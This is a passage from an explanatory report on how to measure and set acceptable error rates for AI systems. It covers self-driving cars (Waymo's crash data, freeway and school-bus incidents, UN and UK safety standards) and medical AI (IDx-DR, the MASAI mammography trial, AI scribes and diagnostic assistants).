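|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The cheapest plan tests 300 outputs and allows no errors. A system with half the permitted error rate fails this test nearly four times in five. To have a reasonable chance of passing, a supplier needs a system with about a tenth of the permitted error rate. Otherwise, the supplier should offer to pay for a larger test.

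The residual error rate also depends on what happens to a failed batch. Suppose a company receives 10,000 AI-coded invoices a week, samples 300, and has staff check the whole batch if the sample contains an error. If the staff correct every error in the invoices they check, the average residual error rate cannot exceed about 0.12%, however bad the AI is, because batches with many errors mostly fail and get corrected, and those that pass usually have few. But if the staff catch only 80% of errors, this limit no longer holds. A batch with a 5% error rate would almost certainly fail and would still have a 1% error rate after the full check.

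### What breaks the inference

All of these calculations assume that the tester can recognise an error. If the tester overlooks one wrong output in five, 300 outputs with no recorded errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 1.25%. Mistakes in the answer key can also make a good system fail. If the key is wrong on 1% of questions, a system that never makes a mistake has only a 5% chance of completing 300 questions with no recorded errors, and no amount of testing against the uncorrected key could show that its error rate is below 0.1%. The problem is worse if the system learned from the same experts who wrote the key, because it may repeat their mistakes and be marked correct.

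The human baseline also depends on whether unreported errors are counted. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for US drivers, but about 382 when they include an estimate of unreported crashes. A self-driving fleet that recorded every crash and had 300 over the same distance would have a crash rate 58% higher than the first figure but 21% lower than the second.

Test cases also have to resemble real use. Suppose a system gets 0.1% of routine cases wrong and 5% of difficult ones. If 2% of the test cases are difficult, its measured error rate is about 0.2%. If 20% of the cases in a specialist clinic are difficult, its error rate there is about 1.1%. To correct for this, a tester needs to know the error rate for each kind of case and the clinic's mix, not just the overall result. Waymo makes a similar correction to its human baseline by weighting local crash rates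 according to where its cars drive. It can't correct for conditions its cars haven't driven in, and its cities have had no appreciable snow, so its record is weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

A sample provides less evidence when errors cluster. Asking a system the same question 300 times counts as only one trial if it always gives the same answer. Similarly, 300 notes from ten doctors provide less evidence than 300 notes from 300 doctors, because a system that struggles with one doctor's accent will get many of that doctor's notes wrong. To account for this, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With 30 notes from each doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 notes count as about 77. Even if all 300 were correct, they would support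 only the claim that the error rate is below roughly 4%.

Even a large test can include too few cases from a subgroup to show that the system meets its target for that group. If 3,000 error-free outputs include 150 for patients in a minority group, the test supports an error rate below 0.1% overall but only below 2% for that group. The same problem affects Waymo's results for Atlanta, where its cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles. Waymo presents this as a 100% reduction from the human rate of 0.22 per million miles. By the rule of three, however, those miles support only a rate below 0.35 per million, so they can't rule out that the cars are as dangerous as human drivers there. The combined evidence from all five cities is much stronger, but it applies to Atlanta only if the cars drive about as well there as elsewhere.

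Software updates make old evidence partly obsolete. If a fleet driving 17 million miles a month received new software every month, even a month without deaths would only support the claim that that version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. Adding up the miles of all versions assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. That assumption may be reasonable for a small change to the route planner, but it may not be for a new perception system.

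Developers can reuse some of the old evidence by replaying recordings from earlier drives through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer then has to show that the recorded situations match those the new version would meet. They may not match, because a car that brakes later or keeps closer to other vehicles ends up in different situations. Evidence can also go out of date while the software stays the same, a problem statisticians call drift. This happens, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients.

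### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful and provide little information about how a car handles danger, so scenario-based testing concentrates on situations that test this. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how it works under a framework that a United Nations working party on vehicle regulation is developing. Testers collect scenarios from accident records and everyday driving, then select those the car could meet in the conditions it is designed for. They run most of these in simulation and repeat some on a test track or public road. To estimate overall risk, they multiply how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then add up the results.

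Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every million miles. If a car avoids the child in all 3,000 simulated runs, the tester can use the rule of three to claim a collision rate below one in 1,000 such events, or one per billion miles. Showing this on the road would take 3 billion miles. The simulated result relies on an estimate of how often children run out, which is also uncertain. If the tester has 95% confidence in each of the two rates, the confidence in their product may be only 90%.

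The simulation also has to be realistic, which testers can establish only by comparing it with physical tests. The number of possible scenarios is practically infinite, so a car can pass every scenario in the database and still fail in one that nobody thought to include. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including this one, and found that none could fully replace road testing.

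When a human reviewer backs up an AI system, testers need to measure how often the reviewer catches the cases that the system actually gets wrong. Testing the two separately is enough only if their misses are independent. In that case, if each misses one case in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million, and testers can examine each with thousands of cases instead of testing the pair with millions. But a tumour too faint for the software is probably hard for the radiologist to see as well. If the radiologist misses half of the tumours that the software misses, the pair misses one in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

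### Monitoring after release

Since no test before release can show whether a system meets its target, Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Op den Camp and de Gelder want monitoring to give an early warning when a car departs from the behaviour regulators approved, including after an update. Waymo assesses each software release before deploying it, then uses crash data to check whether those assessments were sound.

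Monitoring is slow to detect a change in the error rate when errors are rare. Suppose a hospital audits 100 of the 10,000 notes its AI scribe writes each week, and an update triples the rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 0.3%. Over three months, the auditor would expect to find about four errors instead of one. Four or more would be hard to dismiss as bad luck, but the auditor has only a 55% chance of finding that many. In those three months, the update would add about 260 serious errors to patients' records. Relying on complaints instead of audits costs less but works only for errors that someone notices.

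A developer can limit the damage by releasing each version to a small part of the fleet first. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and the new version drives 1% of them, it covers 500,000 miles in three months. Human drivers have about one reported crash in that distance, so the trial would reveal a version that crashes every 50,000 miles, but not one that doubles the rate of fatal crashes.

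## Automated driving and the careful, competent driver

### The standard in the UN rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The rules require a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful ...", rather than a specific number of crashes per mile. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

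There are two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it isn't binding until a government turns it into domestic law. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

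A manufacturer shows that it meets the standard by submitting a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car avoids a child who runs out from behind a parked van at least as often as a careful driver would. The argument might be that the car detects the child earlier, and the evidence would come from simulations, track tests and road trials. The authority judges whether the simulations are realistic and can demand audits or further tests. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor and report their performance, so a false claim should eventually be discovered.

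According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. A fixed test would make manufacturers easier to compare, but they could tune their cars to pass it. A safety case has a different drawback, because the manufacturer helps to define the careful driver. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could compare the car with a reference driver, such as a model of a person who brakes a second after a hazard appears, or check it against a list of careful behaviours. The guidance doesn't treat either approach as better. If one manufacturer's model driver reacts in one second and another's in one and a half, an authority that accepts both safety cases is applying two different standards.

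### Three options in Britain

Britain began working on the same question before the UN rules existed. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) lists the three safety standards the commissions considered for these vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

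A hypothetical example shows how far a careful driver's crash rate can be from the average. Suppose careful people drive 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted people drive the other 10% and have 11 per million. The average is then two per million miles. Suppose also that careful drivers are at fault in 40% of their crashes, or 0.4 per million miles.

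| Standard | Injury crashes allowed per million miles |
|---|---:|
| Safer than the average driver | Below 2.0 |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 1.0 |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | 0.6 |

A car with 1.6 injury crashes per million miles would have 20% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. It would have a positive risk balance, because there would be fewer crashes if it replaced all human drivers. But a careful driver who switched to it would have 60% more crashes than before.

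Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim for a level of safety equivalent to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers, and for British roads to be safer than they would be without automated vehicles. In June 2026 the department published ten draft principles for a consultation that closed in September. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows.

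### Behaviours instead of a crash rate

The draft principles mostly describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, and respond safely to emergency services. It should operate only within its design limits. The transport secretary would use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and would report every year on how the authorised fleet performs.

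Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly because there would be too little evidence. British trials are small, and the previous section showed how many miles it takes to prove even a moderate improvement. The human benchmark would also be unreliable, since crash rates vary between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. The transport secretary also has to authorise a vehicle before it has driven enough to have a crash rate.

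Countries also license human drivers by judging their behaviour, and learners don't have to prove a crash rate. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for automated vehicles. For its work on automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

A driving test works partly because people are alike. An examiner who watches a learner handle ten junctions can assume that the learner will also cope with an eleventh where a branch hides half the sign. An automated car may handle a thousand junctions and still fail at that one. The department's claim that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers is an assumption that only crash data from vehicles already on the road can confirm. The annual reports would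 therefore have to provide much of the safety evidence that a numerical target would have required before authorisation.

### Whether the bar is too low

When the government asked for evidence in 2025, a number of respondents said that matching a careful driver was too low a standard for machines with these capabilities, and feared that it would reduce public acceptance. A computer doesn't get tired or drunk, so a car that only matches a sober, attentive person may make poor use of that advantage. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, calls human drivers a reasonable starting point but says that a fleet has to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

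The department replies that a careful driver is already better than the average one, and that nobody has defined a higher standard. Respondents who tried to describe one listed many of the same behaviours. A higher standard would also add to the international requirements, and the department expects it to delay vehicles that would make roads safer.

The reply about definitions is convincing for behaviours, because it is hard to say what it would mean to stop at a red light more carefully than a careful driver. It is less convincing for outcomes, because "half the injury crashes of a careful driver" is easy to define, though hard to measure. The argument about delay depends on how good the vehicles are. A stricter standard would keep vehicles that only just match careful drivers off the road, but it need not delay far safer ones if their developers could prove they were that safe.

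### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
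| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.029 per million miles, or 13% of the benchmark.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. They count the vehicles that crashed rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark of crashes per mile would make human drivers look much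 safer than they are.

The researchers weight local crash rates by where Waymo drives. They also raise the benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate how often people crash.

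Crash rates are higher late at night, but the researchers still can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but the similar reduction in airbag deployments suggests that this explains little of the result. The figures also omit crashes in which a Waymo car caused other vehicles to collide without being touched, because police data also leave out vehicles that cause a crash without contact. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check the calculations.

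### From the average driver to the careful one

Waymo's published benchmark includes people who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. For testing software before release, the company uses a more demanding comparison, a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The tenth British draft principle is that comparisons with human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published benchmark would not meet this principle because it doesn't represent British drivers and it includes people who were drunk.

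Even so, the margin is large enough that the missing benchmark may not matter much. For Waymo's cars to have more injury crashes than careful drivers, careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer than average, compared with 50% fewer in the hypothetical example above. Insurance claims provide a partial check. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Drivers of newer cars are not necessarily careful, but comparing Waymo with them removes some of the advantage of a modern vehicle. On city streets like these, Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than careful drivers.

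Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The company doesn't publish who was at fault, so the figures can't show how many involved an inattentive person hitting a Waymo car, or how often the car had braked in a way that a careful driver would have avoided.

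Waymo relies on its safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough, and doesn't treat its crash record as proof. In 2025 and 2026, its cars made mistakes on freeways and near school buses that the crash record could not have revealed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. It has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers, so the 95% reduction doesn't apply to freeways.

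Federal records described in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* show 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June 2026 recalled all 3,871 cars with the software. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into*, the cars entered these areas because they sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

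Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to drive around police vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Sataua, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit.

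Waymo's cars could have had a far better crash record than human drivers and still have badly hurt people through a fault the company already knew about. If that fault had caused five more crashes over the 271 million miles, each seriously injuring a road worker, Waymo would have had eight serious crashes instead of three, and its reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 86%.

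Because of the restriction, some passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers, who could be more dangerous than Waymo's vehicles, though there is no freeway benchmark to settle this. The restriction still seems proportionate, because the DMV left the service on surface streets alone, where the evidence is strong, and acted only where a known fault had come back after Waymo tried to fix it. A safety case depends on the developer's ability to find and correct faults, so a failed correction weakens the whole case, even if no one is hurt. The DMV says it will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

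### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars failed to stop, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one case, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was still crossing. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during student pick-up and drop-off, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would.

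Waymo completed a software update in November 2025 and filed a recall in December after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. But in a statement quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, he added that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

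The problem continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) preliminary account of one incident. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It messaged a remote worker in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

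Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. The car's behaviour would therefore have been acceptable by the standard of the average driver on that street, but a careful driver would have waited.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update was adequate. It said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete. A query is not a finding that the update failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often the cars pass stopped school buses, or whether they do so more often than human drivers.

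There are no reports of injuries in the 25 cases from Austin and Atlanta, but 25 cases are too few to show that the cars avoid children reliably enough to make the violations harmless. By the rule of three, 25 passes without an injury rule out only an injury rate above about 12% per pass. In January, one of the cars struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, an incident that NHTSA is investigating separately.

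## Medical tests and diagnostic assistants

A regulator can approve medical software for a single narrow job, whereas a driverless car has to cope with whatever happens on its roads. An error rate that is acceptable for one medical job may be unacceptable for another, even with the same software and patients.

Transpara is a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suspicious. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, found that version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected. If a clinic uses the score to decide which scans its radiologists read first, the other 129 of every 1,000 such cancers wait a little longer. If the clinic instead lets the software clear every woman who scores below 10, with no radiologist looking, 129 women with cancer go home believing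 they are well. The same 12.9% rate of low scores could therefore be acceptable for the first use but not for the second.

### Setting the goal before the trial

To set a tolerable error rate, a developer first states which patients the software is for, who will use it, and what happens after each possible result. These facts determine how much harm a miss or a false alarm does, and the ratio of those harms determines how readily the software should raise an alarm. The developer and the regulator then agree on a performance goal, such as a minimum sensitivity and specificity, and the developer runs a trial to test whether the software meets it.

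The accuracy goal has to be set before the trial because much diagnostic software produces a score, and moving the cut-off to reduce missed cases increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose a program correctly identifies 95% of people with a disease and 70% of people without it at one cut-off, but 80% and 92% at another. A company that had already seen both results could pass at the first cut-off by saying that sensitivity mattered, or at the second by saying that specificity did.

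### A retinopathy test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 people in the US to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and within seconds the software reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it hasn't, or that the photographs aren't good enough.

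The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the agency treats a missed case as the main danger because it can delay treatment. The agency considers this risk low, partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and the patient should be tested again. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway.

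*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the authorisation. It calls sensitivity a safety criterion because the software's main job is to find people who need further examination. Specificity matters because it affects how many people get an unnecessary referral. The exact goals for both measures reflected regulatory requirements and expected enrolment rather than a calculation of harm like the one in the break-even rule.

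| | Level the trial had to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial had two sets of numbers because an estimate from a few hundred patients is uncertain. To succeed, it had to rule out a sensitivity as low as 75% and a specificity as low as 77.5%. The researchers chose the number of patients so that the trial would probably succeed if the true figures were 85% and 82.5%. The software passed easily. The best estimate of its sensitivity was above 85%, but the confidence interval extends below that, so the trial didn't prove that the software finds at least 85% of cases.

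IDx-DR, which no doctor checks, has a sensitivity of 87%. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Many patients also never have the examination. Suppose 100 patients of a practice have retinopathy that needs a referral. If half of them attend their annual examination and the examiner finds 73% of cases, about 37 are found. IDx-DR, used on all 100 during ordinary visits, would find about 87. These patients still have to see a specialist, so the advantage disappears if fewer than about two in five do.

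### Which patients the software missed

In the trial, IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 people with the disease and raised false alarms for 65 of 621 without it. Referring everyone would have caught those 25 but would have added 556 unnecessary referrals. Using the software is better than referring everyone unless a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. That ratio would be higher in an ordinary practice, because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases.

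Most of the cases the software missed were less urgent. It found all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina that only a three-dimensional scan could reliably show, finding 16 of 19 cases.

Testing again later can catch a case the software missed, but only if something has changed. In a separate study, staff put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. Repeating the test the same afternoon would therefore catch few of the misses, and waiting a year helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see.

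The reference standard also made a large difference. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, where experts judged the same photographs as the software. A regulator who relied on that result would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 cases, but in the trial it missed 13. For the trial's reference standard, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, along with three-dimensional scans, and three expert readers graded the photographs. The software judged pictures taken by clinic staff with four hours' training. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to these differences and to the laboratory test's less representative selection of patients.

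Forty patients had no complete reference reading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the 85% goal but above the 75% that the trial had to rule out.

### What regulators ask of later devices

The FDA created a new device category based on IDx-DR, and its rules set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. They require the developer to report both, with confidence intervals, along with the probability that a positive or negative result is correct. The developer must test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, and measure how much the results vary between operators and cameras. It must also train operators, warn doctors not to use the device for other diseases, and specify in advance how large a technical change must be before it could affect safety or effectiveness.

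Later versions can then use the original as a benchmark. According to Innolitics, version 2.3 of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for version 2.0, and a specificity of 90.1%, compared with 89.5%. It produced a result for slightly fewer patients, 95.2% instead of 96.4%. Comparing versions is easier than deriving a new goal each time, but small losses can add up. If each version could be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points and make the test unacceptable. Each version should therefore always be compared with the original goal as well as the previous version.

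FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets developers of AI devices seek advance approval for planned changes. The developer submits a plan describing the changes and how it will test them. If FDA approves the plan, the developer can release changes that stay within it without a new application.

Setting goals before the trial is still part of the process. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a company-funded trial of a later retinopathy test with a cheaper handheld camera. The researchers designed the endpoints with advice from the FDA and registered them publicly on 29 March 2023, 26 days after they began enrolling patients but eight months before they finished.

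### Replacing a second reader

IDx-DR brought a test to practices that often had none. Sweden's breast screening already works well, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, so the question is whether AI can take over part of the work without making screening worse.

Because no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, researchers choose a non-inferiority margin before they see the results. The margin is the largest worsening they will accept, and the new method passes if the trial rules out a worsening that large. A narrower margin protects patients better but requires a bigger trial.

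The MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned them to standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7 scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

After 80,000 women had enrolled, an early check tested whether the trial was safe to continue. To pass, the AI group had to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a rate of 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the standard-reading group. The check would have caught a very large drop in detection, but a method that missed a third of the cancers found by standard reading would still have passed.

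The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Counting only the cancers found at screening would reveal nothing about the ones that radiologists and software both missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final results, while Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give detection and workload:

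| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

### What the 20% margin permitted

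The margin was 20%, so the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate in the AI group more than 1.2 times the rate with standard reading. The standard group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which puts the limit at 2.11 per 1,000, or about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. AI-supported reading saved radiologists about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women. At that limit, there would be one additional interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved.

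The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.2. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so they show that the AI method isn't much worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

It was also a hard test to pass. If the rates in the two groups had been equal, the confidence interval would have extended to about 1.3 and the method would have failed. With so few interval cancers, a method exactly as good as two radiologists would pass less than a quarter of the time. A failure would therefore have been weak evidence against the AI, and a hospital that took "did not show non-inferiority" to mean "is inferior" could have rejected a good system.

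The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is also hard to interpret, because sensitivity counts every additional cancer as a success, whether or not finding it helped the patient. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still have helped, since many were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. But some may never have caused harm, and treating those women would not have benefited them.

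Still, MASAI is strong evidence for the use it tested. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. In a statement quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. The results don't justify letting the software clear scans on its own, because no woman in the trial was screened that way. The trial also couldn't show whether radiologists lose skill after years of working with the software.

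The evidence also applies most directly to version 1.7. In the Norwegian records, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of them would get a second reader under MASAI's rule. But the share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. An update can improve detection of the cancers that radiologists already find without much improving detection of those they miss.

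### Errors in clinical summaries

A retinopathy test gives one of two answers, so two error rates describe it fairly well. A language model that summarises a consultation produces dozens of statements, any of which could be false, and it can also leave things out. It has no single cut-off to adjust. An invented remark about the weather and an invented penicillin allergy both count as fabrications, but only the allergy can change a patient's treatment.

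Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. They found fabricated content in 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences, and judged that the notes had wrongly omitted the content of 3.45% of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences. They called an error major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it:

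| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| All errors per 100 notes | 42 | 380 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Fabrications were more likely than omissions to be serious, but omissions were so common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors. A hospital that chose a scribe by its fabrication rate alone would overlook most of these major errors. The doctor who signs the note probably also finds omissions harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to notice.

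These rates are averages over 18 combinations of models, prompts and workflows, some much better than others. Asgari and colleagues reduced major errors below the published rates for human-written notes. In the scribe pilot described earlier, doctors found a risk of serious harm in only 5.3% of drafts. The difference probably comes partly from the definition of a serious error and partly from the method, since clinicians with a transcript can find omissions that a busy doctor working from memory would miss.

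A sensible standard for summaries would therefore set a separate limit for each level of harm, as aviation regulators do for aircraft failures. A hospital might tolerate several trivial omissions per note but only one wrong drug or missing allergy in 10,000 notes. Showing that a scribe met the stricter limit would take about 30,000 notes without such an error.

### Harm on the way to the right diagnosis

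Diagnostic assistants are harder to score, because a system can reach the right diagnosis after giving dangerous advice. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 96 admissions to a Chinese hospital's cardiology department. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and had to decide on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. A language model rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and clinicians rated a sample to correct the overall rates.

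In 55.2% of the cases where the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it made at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failures were omitting urgent actions and settling on an answer too early. For example, a system might fail to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day but still correctly diagnose the heart attack by discharge, and it would get full marks on a test that scored only the diagnosis.

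The same method gave 76.2% on admissions to an American hospital and 39.6% on published case descriptions. Privacy rules barred the strongest models from the American records, so the American figure doesn't show that those patients were harder to treat. The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per decision or per admission. The Chinese admissions had nearly five decision points each, so a system that made a potentially harmful decision about one time in six would make at least one in roughly half of all admissions.

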